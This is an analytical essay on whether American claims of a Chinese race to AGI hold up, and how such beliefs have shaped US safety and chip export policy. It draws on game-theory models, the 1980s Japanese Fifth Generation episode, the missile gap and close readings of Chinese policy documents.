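# Mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI strategy and their effect on safety and export policy

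## What the belief claims, and when an error about it matters

The race claim is that China's leadership has made reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first a national goal and is concentrating resources on it. American officials, executives and commentators have used it to defend restrictions on chip sales, faster development and lighter safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the worry to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. By 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, were warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

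People who talk about an AI race are not always making the race claim. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, yet David Sacks, then its lead adviser on AI, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". An official can want to win that contest for customers without believing anything about Beijing's plans for AGI. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, notes that for years people who spoke of an AI race left it unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. The stronger meaning became prominent only in 2024.

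### The basic terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. A government could want AGI in RAND's sense for its factories and have no interest in the stricter kind, so a statement that China "wants AGI" means little unless the speaker says which they mean. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person.

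A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies need large amounts of computing power, or compute, to train and run these models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Because chips are physical goods, a government can stop them at a border more easily than ideas or software. This makes export controls important. These rules forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

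### Four beliefs inside one claim

In its full form the race claim attributes four things to China's leaders:

1. They think AGI is near.
2. They have made reaching it first a national goal.
3. The state they run concentrates resources on it.
4. They expect whoever reaches it first to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the last term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination".

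Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Leaders might think AGI is close but see it much as earlier governments saw electricity, as something to spread through the economy rather than a prize for whoever gets there first. A state might spend heavily on chips and data centres because it wants an independent chip industry, which could look from outside like a push for AGI. Company founders might pursue AGI with their investors' money while the government focuses on other things. The claims also require different evidence. Speeches and party documents bear on what leaders think and want, while budgets and the allocation of compute bear on what the state is doing. What that evidence shows about China is in dispute.

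Even if a rival is racing to build AGI, that does not settle what the United States should do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that it should race: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who that owner is, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. Only the last concerns the rival, and it can be true even if the rival has not started yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the argument, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. Evidence that it had not yet done so in 2024 is consistent with his prediction, but counts against claims that a Chinese programme was already under way.

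### Errors about intent, capability and response

A government can misjudge what its rival wants, what its rival can do, or how its rival will react to the government's policy. Analysts often fail to distinguish these errors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). R1 was good evidence that Chinese engineers could do more with limited chips than many Americans had assumed, but weak evidence of what China's leaders intended. According to Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous.

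Errors about how a rival will respond are easy to overlook because the response has not happened yet. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that denying chips to Chinese firms speeds up the development of Chinese substitutes. Sacks has made a related argument for sales, that it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China an incentive to build its own. Someone who favours controls has to expect the substitutes to arrive too late or work too poorly to matter. Two officials could agree about what Beijing wants and still choose opposite policies because they disagree about how Chinese firms will react.

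Errors about a rival's intent can come from mirror-imaging, the intelligence term for assuming that a rival sees a situation and reasons about it as one does oneself. The first systematic study of such traps was Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA. In the chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warned analysts against filling gaps in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the US government would do. Critics of the race claim think Washington has made this mistake. Many American laboratories and officials picture AGI as a threshold that one party crosses first, and the critics think this leads them to assume that Beijing does too. Transformer describes China as reduced to a "two-dimensional mirror" for American fears and dreams of AGI.

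Mirror-imaging is faulty reasoning, but it can still lead to a correct conclusion. Chinese leaders could come to think about AGI exactly as Aschenbrenner does. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of treating a foreign government as so culturally distinct that it could not share a common ambition. Analysts can guard against both mistakes with Heuer's remedy, which is to state the assumption openly and then ask whether a different one would change the conclusion.

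### When an error about intent changes the best choice

Suppose a government and its rival must each choose between racing and restraint, which means a slower pace with safety rules. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to the government.

| Government's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival races. Restraint is worth 4(1 − p) on average, or 4 − 4p. Racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. Restraint is better only if p is below one half. At p = 0.2, restraint yields 3.2 and racing yields 2.6. At p = 0.8, restraint yields 0.8 and racing yields 1.4. A government that puts the chance at 0.8 when it is 0.2 will therefore race and, on average, get 0.6 less than it would have from restraint.

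The size of the error is a poor guide to whether it matters. A government that puts the probability at 0.9 when it is really 0.6 would race either way. One that puts it at 0.55 when it is really 0.45 makes the wrong choice, though the mistake lowers its payoff by only 0.1.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 5 − 4p, which is 1 more than restraint whatever p is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Perfect knowledge of Beijing's intentions would not change the choice. The dispute is then about the payoffs, particularly whether racing alone is really worth 5.

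Much of the published argument is about that number. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the case as supporters of racing see it, a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They then lower the value of racing alone, because rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres before it dominated anyone, and the value of mutual racing, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. In the revised table, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and mutual racing is worth 1. Racing is no longer strictly better in every case, but it is never worse, so a government would need some further reason to hold back. They ask readers to attend to the order of the payoffs and not their exact size. The order is enough to show whether a belief about intent can matter at all, but the sizes are also needed to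 find the point where the choice changes.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both bear a cost c if either accelerated, since an accident or a war would hurt everyone. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. The gain from accelerating, g, is then (0.5 − x)(A − B). If g is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which both restraining and both accelerating are stable, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. These payoffs imply that restraint is better whenever the chance that the rival accelerates is below 1 − g/c. If g is 2, that threshold is one half when c is 4 and nine tenths when c is 20. A country that thinks the shared danger is very large should therefore restrain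 even when it is fairly sure that its rival will accelerate.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, makes the same point using the chance that a superintelligent AI escapes control. If that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game where mutual restraint is stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough. One commenter objected that a winner might value control of the whole future as highly as it fears extinction, which would raise the required chance to about half. Nobody has measured the chance of an escape or how bad it would be relative to the value of winning.

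Belief in a decisive strategic advantage moves the threshold the other way. If restraining alone means domination by the rival, the value of doing so might be −3 instead of 0. In the first table, restraint would then be better only if the chance of the rival racing were below one fifth, so a modest suspicion that Beijing is racing would be enough to justify racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies that the same assumption also lowers the value of racing, because a state that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes.

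These calculations assume that p stays the same whatever the government does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is unrealistic, because a government that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, suppose the rival races with probability 0.3 if the government restrains itself and 0.7 if it races. Restraint is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.2. Restraint is the better choice whenever racing would raise the rival's probability of racing by more than 0.25. A belief about how the rival would respond can therefore change the government's best choice even where a belief about the rival's fixed intent could not.

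In *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They find that the danger can grow as the teams learn more about each other.

### Risks of the rhetoric itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that talk of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. The dangers they assessed include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. They also wrote that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals for leadership in AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that draws on their paper, describes how the harm can occur even without a competitor, because people start to see ethical considerations as impediments and stop seeing research as a shared international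 project. A regulator who waives a safety test for fear of China exposes the public to the same risk whether or not China is racing.

American talk of a race can also influence the rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing now but think it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. In the first table, rhetoric that raised the chance of the rival racing from 0.3 to 0.6 would make a false belief true and racing the better choice. Direct evidence of this effect is thin. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the 2025 AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.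 This single remark makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

Liu and Widder describe a loop in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. So if China built more chip factories after American controls, this could reflect a long-standing ambition or a reaction to the controls, and the order of events is often the only way to tell which.

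Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further than the 2018 paper. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is a factual claim about China and about who is telling the story, and the risks of rhetoric are not evidence for it. The sceptics are also not fully independent of one another, because Transformer's article rests largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him for their statement that China is not racing.

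### Three questions for each case

When someone has defended a decision by citing a belief about a rival, the first question is whether the belief appears in the official reasons. An executive's speech or a newspaper essay shows that the idea was circulating. The text of a rule, or an official's explanation of the rule, shows that the government was willing to rely on the idea, although officials sometimes leave out their real reasons.

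A fair judgment of whether the evidence supported a belief depends on what analysts could have known when the government acted, since a reasonable belief can turn out false and an unsupported guess can turn out true.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the government would have adopted the policy without the belief, because several motives usually support the same policy. Officials may want to keep advanced chips from a foreign army whatever its government thinks about AGI, and a company may oppose a safety bill for reasons that have nothing to do with China. It helps to check whether people wanted the same policy before the belief became common, and whether the policy changed when the belief did. Much the same language of a race accompanied tighter limits on chips for China under President Biden and arguments for selling China chips under President Trump.

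## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American response

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented plans for a new kind of computer at an international conference in Tokyo. It called the project the Fifth Generation because engineers grouped earlier computers into generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips. In 1982, MITI opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work over about ten years. Many Americans saw the project as an attempt to take the lead in computing, and their alarm helped justify a large military research programme, an industry consortium and a looser antitrust law. This is the earliest large case of a belief about a rival's AI strategy affecting American policy.

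### What Japan set out to build

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas an ordinary computer carries out a list of instructions in order. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and a rule says that a parent's mother is a grandmother. A program in Prolog, the logic language that ICOT started from, can then find Yumi's grandmother without being told how to search. Each use of a rule is one inference. Several rules can often apply at once, so ICOT wanted to divide the work among many processors running in parallel.

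*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces a Japanese participant's account of the targets. ICOT was to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. The broader, less precise aim was to build computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge and translate between languages. MITI paid about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four and a total of 54 billion over 11 years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts the total to $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

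MITI's planners thought Japan had caught up with the best foreign computers and wanted to move on to riskier, original research that would also benefit other countries. Near the start of the project, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote that it would raise Japan's prestige and answer the charge that the country only exploited imported knowledge (quoted in Shapiro 1992, *Report*). *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya 1996) goes further and says that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. This was a convenient defence after the project had failed commercially, and Shapiro's early account also mentions machines for the major applications of the next decade. But the interest in prestige and original research did date from the beginning. MITI also invited foreign institutes to take part and presented interim results at international meetings.

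### How Americans read the project

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum had helped pioneer expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and companies had just begun to pay for them. COMPUTE! (1983), a magazine for home computer users, reported the book's claim that Japan had started a ten-year "crash program" to develop a new type of supercomputer. The book predicted that the project would largely succeed and warned that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it organised a comparable effort.

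The fear had some basis. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade and had done well in cars and consumer electronics. Japan's government was also funding AI research.

"Crash program" was a poor description of ICOT. John McCarthy, who created the AI programming language LISP, visited the institute and described it in a *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He reported that it had about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35 and on loan from Japanese companies for three years. This was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort, although MITI planned to expand it. McCarthy expected the parallel machines to work because building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted that ten years would be enough to make computers that used knowledge intelligently, since that required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He asked who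 at ICOT was working on common-sense reasoning and was told that no one was.

Events supported McCarthy on both points. The book's forecast that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s also failed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had misjudged both Japan's strategy, by treating a modest research project as a bid to take over an industry, and its capability, by expecting the project to succeed. The announcement contributed to the confusion by mixing firm targets with distant hopes. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who assessed the project at its end, wrote that he thought the public had mistaken its vision of knowledge engineering for its final targets.

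### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The largest American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades. To win support for the programme, the men who promoted it cited a Japanese threat they hardly believed in.

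Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for university research after lean years in the 1970s. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. His proposal reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its project. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA originally commissioned, reports that Cooper came to believe the Fifth Generation was no major threat to the United States. The Japanese project still gave him what the book calls a "potent political lever" for getting new money.

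The stated reasons for DARPA's plan changed from draft to draft. In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the outside threat. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), appeared on 28 October. It set out spending of $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million in total over five years. Its summary bases the case for the program on military needs and economic strength and does not mention Japan. The money was to produce a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

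Japan mattered much more in Congress. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long funded, told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could meet the challenge. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested.

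Cooper and Kahn went to Japan and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind in AI and taking the wrong approach. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later said, and he told Roland and Shiman that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

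Fear of Japan therefore helped get the money through Congress, but it did not create the programme. Kahn would have wanted the research in any case, and Cooper wanted to support Reagan's military build-up and move university research into industry. Without the Japanese project, Congress might well have approved a smaller programme, or approved it later, though nothing in the record shows how much smaller it would have been.

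The alarm was also out of proportion to Japan's spending. MITI's 8 billion yen for the first three years was worth roughly $33 million at the exchange rates of the time. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three years of its own program, on top of its existing computing budget. The Japanese figure excludes companies' own spending on related work, but they would have had to spend a great deal to close a ninefold gap.

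### The consortium, the antitrust law and Alvey

American companies also organised a response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida. He was acting partly on warnings about Japan from Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. It had 19 members when it opened in September 1983 and spent about $300 million over the next eight years on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design.

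Japan's influence on MCC's founding is well documented, but the members had other reasons to cooperate. Long-range research often benefits a whole industry more than the company that pays for it, so firms gain by sharing the cost. Concern about American chips also predated the Fifth Generation project. The Pentagon began a programme to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the Tokyo conference.

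Companies that did research together risked lawsuits under the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to collude. One historian cited by Roland and Shiman believes that IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC for this reason. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. Under the act, registered ventures that lost a case owed only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991.

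Roland and Shiman treat the law as part of Congress's reaction to Japan's computer programmes. It came closer than anything else in this episode to loosening regulation in the name of competing with a rival, but the belief behind it was sounder than the one about AI. MITI did organise joint research among Japanese firms, and American firms did face a legal obstacle to doing the same. MCC had been open for a year when the law passed, so Congress was protecting an arrangement that companies had been willing to start without the law.

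Britain's Alvey Programme also began with the Tokyo conference. Japan had invited Britain to join its project, and a delegation of officials, academics and business representatives attended in October 1981. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom then recommended a national research programme, which the government approved in 1983 with a budget of £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public money. The order of events supports the usual account of Alvey as a reaction to Japan. But the British computer maker ICL was also negotiating with the Japanese company Fujitsu to secure its own survival, and British AI researchers had been short of money since a hostile official review in 1973. For them, as for Kahn, the Japanese announcement came at a good moment. Gaines writes in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the proposal was a shock at first, and that Western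 researchers then quickly reoriented their work to match it.

### What the programmes left behind

ICOT built five models of parallel machine. The largest had 512 processors, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. The speeds Kahaner reports imply about 200,000 inferences a second for each processor. If 512 processors worked together perfectly, they would just reach the bottom of the original target range of 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second.

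The software was harder. Prolog had no built-in way to run many processes at once, so ICOT designed a new language in which a processor commits to one applicable rule and does not go back to try the others. This made parallel processing easier but gave up some of the automatic searching that had made Prolog attractive. Most of the resulting programs ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, and in 1993 MITI began a two-year follow-on project to move them to ordinary computers.

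*The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, by Watkins, reprints a June 1992 *New York Times* story that said the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had moved in another direction during the decade. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The story also credited the project with training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. Bibel put the economic effect at probably close to zero in 1992, but he expected it to become very large in time. He admired ICOT's use of logic to design both the machines and their programs.

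Strategic Computing did not produce the promised machine intelligence either. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and carried the stronger ones into a new high-performance computing programme to develop very fast parallel machines for hard scientific problems. MCC closed in 2000. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning that America would fall behind without a coordinated effort is hard to test, because America made several such efforts. But the Fifth Generation fell short because of its own technical choices and changes in the market, so the American programmes probably did not decide the outcome.

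The false alarm arguably still did some good, because it brought money to useful research. It is hard to persuade a legislature to fund basic computing research, since the benefits are distant and often go to people who did not pay for it. Fear of Japan helped researchers win that funding. Strategic Computing supported parallel computers and start-ups such as Thinking Machines, and because the money was new, DARPA did not have to take it from other computing projects.

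However, alarm is a poor guide to which research deserves support. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, warned in a 1984 Pentagon advisory report that the programme could waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also finds mixed results and suggests that many of the goals were premature. McCarthy had argued that an Apollo-style project needs a precise plan from the start and cuts everything outside it, which would be disastrous when nobody knows which research will matter. His argument applies equally to the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

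Bowen observes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody in 1983 could have known the web was the better investment. Still, if parallel computing was worth $1 billion, it was worth that regardless of what Japan was doing. The false belief about Japan was useful only because Congress found it more persuasive than the real case for the research.

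### The missile gap

American officials had misjudged a rival in a similar way between 1957 and 1961. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that it could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. The estimates relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite mission returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As later missions photographed more of the country, analysts found very few launch sites. They lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 50 and 100 in June 1961 and to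 between 10 and 25 that September. The true number was about four, but Kennedy's administration continued to expand the American missile force.

In both cases Americans took a real achievement or announcement and inferred a much larger effort behind it. The missile dispute was easier to settle because the first Soviet intercontinental missiles needed large, fixed launch sites that satellites could photograph. Everyone agreed on what counted as a missile, and once the photographs covered the likely sites, finding nothing there was strong evidence. An intention to build AGI is much harder to observe. A satellite can show the size of a data centre, but the same chips can train a frontier model or run software for factories and hospitals. People also disagree about what AGI is, and a government with no plan to build it today can adopt one next year without building anything new. Spending, hiring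 and researchers' actual work are better evidence than buildings alone, though they still leave room for dispute. McCarthy learned a good deal about ICOT by finding out how many people worked there and what they were working on, but ICOT let him in and answered his questions, and analysts of a closed programme would not have that access.

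## What Chinese officials and AI companies say about AGI

Analysts can read what China's leaders publish, but they cannot question them the way McCarthy questioned the engineers at ICOT. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans that tell ministries and provinces what to work on. After meetings of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, state media publish an official summary, or readout. These texts are good evidence of what the leadership has told the rest of the state to do, but weaker evidence of what any leader privately expects.

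### The 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 speech

In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council aimed to match foreign competitors by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025 and make China the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The OECD's summary of the targets, *National New Generation AI Plan*, also lists a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy*, one principle of the plan was to use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects.

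Whether these ambitions included AGI depends on how one reads a single phrase. The fullest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. It translates one of the 2017 research goals as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In Chinese, the word for "general" can modify "mathematical models" instead of "artificial intelligence". The goal would then be general mathematical models for AI, an ordinary aim for theoretical research. The article also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

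In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. He urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field and described AI as a strategic lever in global technological competition. He wanted breakthroughs in theory and Chinese control of key technologies. The speech is good evidence that Xi thought AI mattered to national power, but he did not mention AGI, and everything he said could apply to AI in factories and weapons.

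### One phrase with two meanings

That changed in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous. In a meeting readout, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The last four characters mean artificial intelligence, and the first two, *tongyong*, are an everyday word for something with many uses. Chinese speakers use the whole phrase for both AGI and general-purpose AI, meaning a system that can do many tasks rather than only one, such as recognising faces. ChatGPT, for example, was plainly general-purpose AI in 2023, but few people thought it was AGI.

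In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic pointed out that party media often clarify a major announcement afterwards. A couple of months after the Politburo's April 2023 meeting, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred directly to the meeting's readout. It explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI, and described general-purpose AI as still in its "early stages". On that account, the Politburo meant systems that can do several jobs.

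The ministries seem to have understood the term the same way. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, it listed it alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects involved data centres with only 1,024 AI chips. In April 2025 the state research institute CCID (2025) published a report on the 通用人工智能 industry that measured its growth by the market for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, so it was using the term for AI that already existed rather than for future human-level AI.

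The Believer replied that everyone was talking about AGI in spring 2023, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI when they chose the phrase. That is plausible, and an article in *People's Daily* doesn't officially settle what the Politburo meant. But even if the leaders discussed human-level AI, that doesn't show they made it a national goal.

### The two main texts of 2025

The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. Jamestown emphasises Xi's instruction to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese word translated as "decisive opportunity", 先机, means an early opening or head start. The original is still competitive, but "decisive" wrongly suggests a belief that one advance could settle the contest. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) stresses other passages from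 the same session. In its headline, the state broadcaster told readers to "maintain an application-oriented approach". Xi called for companies to lead the integration of AI with industry, for Chinese-controlled hardware and software, and for more basic research. A government could pursue all of these aims without holding any view about AGI.

In August 2025 the State Council set numerical targets for its AI adoption policy, the AI+ initiative. *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), usually known in English as the AI+ opinions, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Smart devices, AI agents and similar products are to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The numerical targets measure how widely people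 and organisations use AI, so a provincial official could meet them with models well behind the American frontier if enough people used them.

### The five-year plan of 2026

On 5 March 2026 China's government submitted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030, to the National People's Congress, and the legislature approved it later that month. One sentence in the plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. The same sentence ends with a call to explore development paths for 通用人工智能, often translated as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The consultancy Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

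Experts immediately disagreed about the translation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by Stanford University, the writer Johanna Costigan translated the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and contrasted it with American definitions based on human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, translated it in the same collection as "artificial general intelligence". The state news agency Xinhua also used that translation in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* noted that the same characters had appeared in Chinese plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than the 2017 document because officials' promotions usually depend on it.

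The best argument for translating 通用人工智能 as AGI comes from the next sentence of the plan, which calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop in parallel. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the planners therefore had a separate term for general-purpose models and treated 通用人工智能 as something else. The plan also calls for researchers to look for a path to 通用人工智能, which would be odd if the phrase meant general-purpose models, because Chinese companies already sell those. The planners could still have meant some broader kind of general-purpose AI, but after March 2026 it is no longer safe to assume that the phrase has nothing to do with AGI.

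Even on that reading, the government's commitment to AGI is small. In the plan, it asks researchers to "explore" AGI but orders full implementation of AI+. It uses competitive language for AI's industrial applications instead, telling officials to seize the commanding heights of that field. It reserves "unconventional measures" for a list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools, basic software and biomanufacturing, but not AGI. Costigan noted that the government's work report for 2026, submitted on the same day, did not mention AGI. She concluded that Beijing sees it as a longer-term research goal that is not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

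Two small signs point the other way. A list of brain-science projects includes building a general intelligence system modelled on the brain, which is a firmer instruction than "explore". The plan also orders feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. A developer training a frontier model would need one, but so would a cloud company with many industrial customers.

### Is AGI at the centre of the strategy?

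Jamestown argues that frontier research and adoption are two pillars of one strategy. Breakthroughs give the state control over general intelligence, and adoption brings the growth and legitimacy that support the research. On this view, Beijing's interest in factories and hospitals is not evidence that it is indifferent to AGI. The warning is fair, because a government can want both, just as American companies that pursue AGI also sell software to hospitals.

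Jamestown infers AGI ambitions from national texts that are weak evidence for them. It writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", finds a "tacit endorsement" of AGI in the April 2025 session, and concludes that the AI+ opinions "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation. The passages it relies on concern basic theory, large models, agents and self-reliance. A government that wanted the best possible AI and had never considered AGI would have written much the same words. And if adoption counts as part of an AGI strategy, evidence that the government is focused on adoption can't count against Jamestown's theory.

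Jamestown also cites a speech by the head of Alibaba as a sign of what the "Party-state" now believes. But Alibaba is a private company with its own reasons to talk about AGI, so the speech is evidence about Alibaba rather than the Party-state.

Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI, which they defined as AI that can at least match humans on most cognitive tasks. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate for reaching it. They added that the leadership had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (July 2025), an overview by the consultancy Sinolytics, also found that China had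 not officially designated AGI a national goal, although officials and companies were mentioning it more often.

ChinaTalk reached a similar verdict after its staged debate, which the Skeptic won mainly because there was no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. ChinaTalk applied a demanding standard, asking whether officials believed that AI would likely surpass humans in essentially every kind of thinking within years. An official who had AGI as a goal and was funding research on it today, but didn't expect human-level AI until 2045, would not meet that standard.

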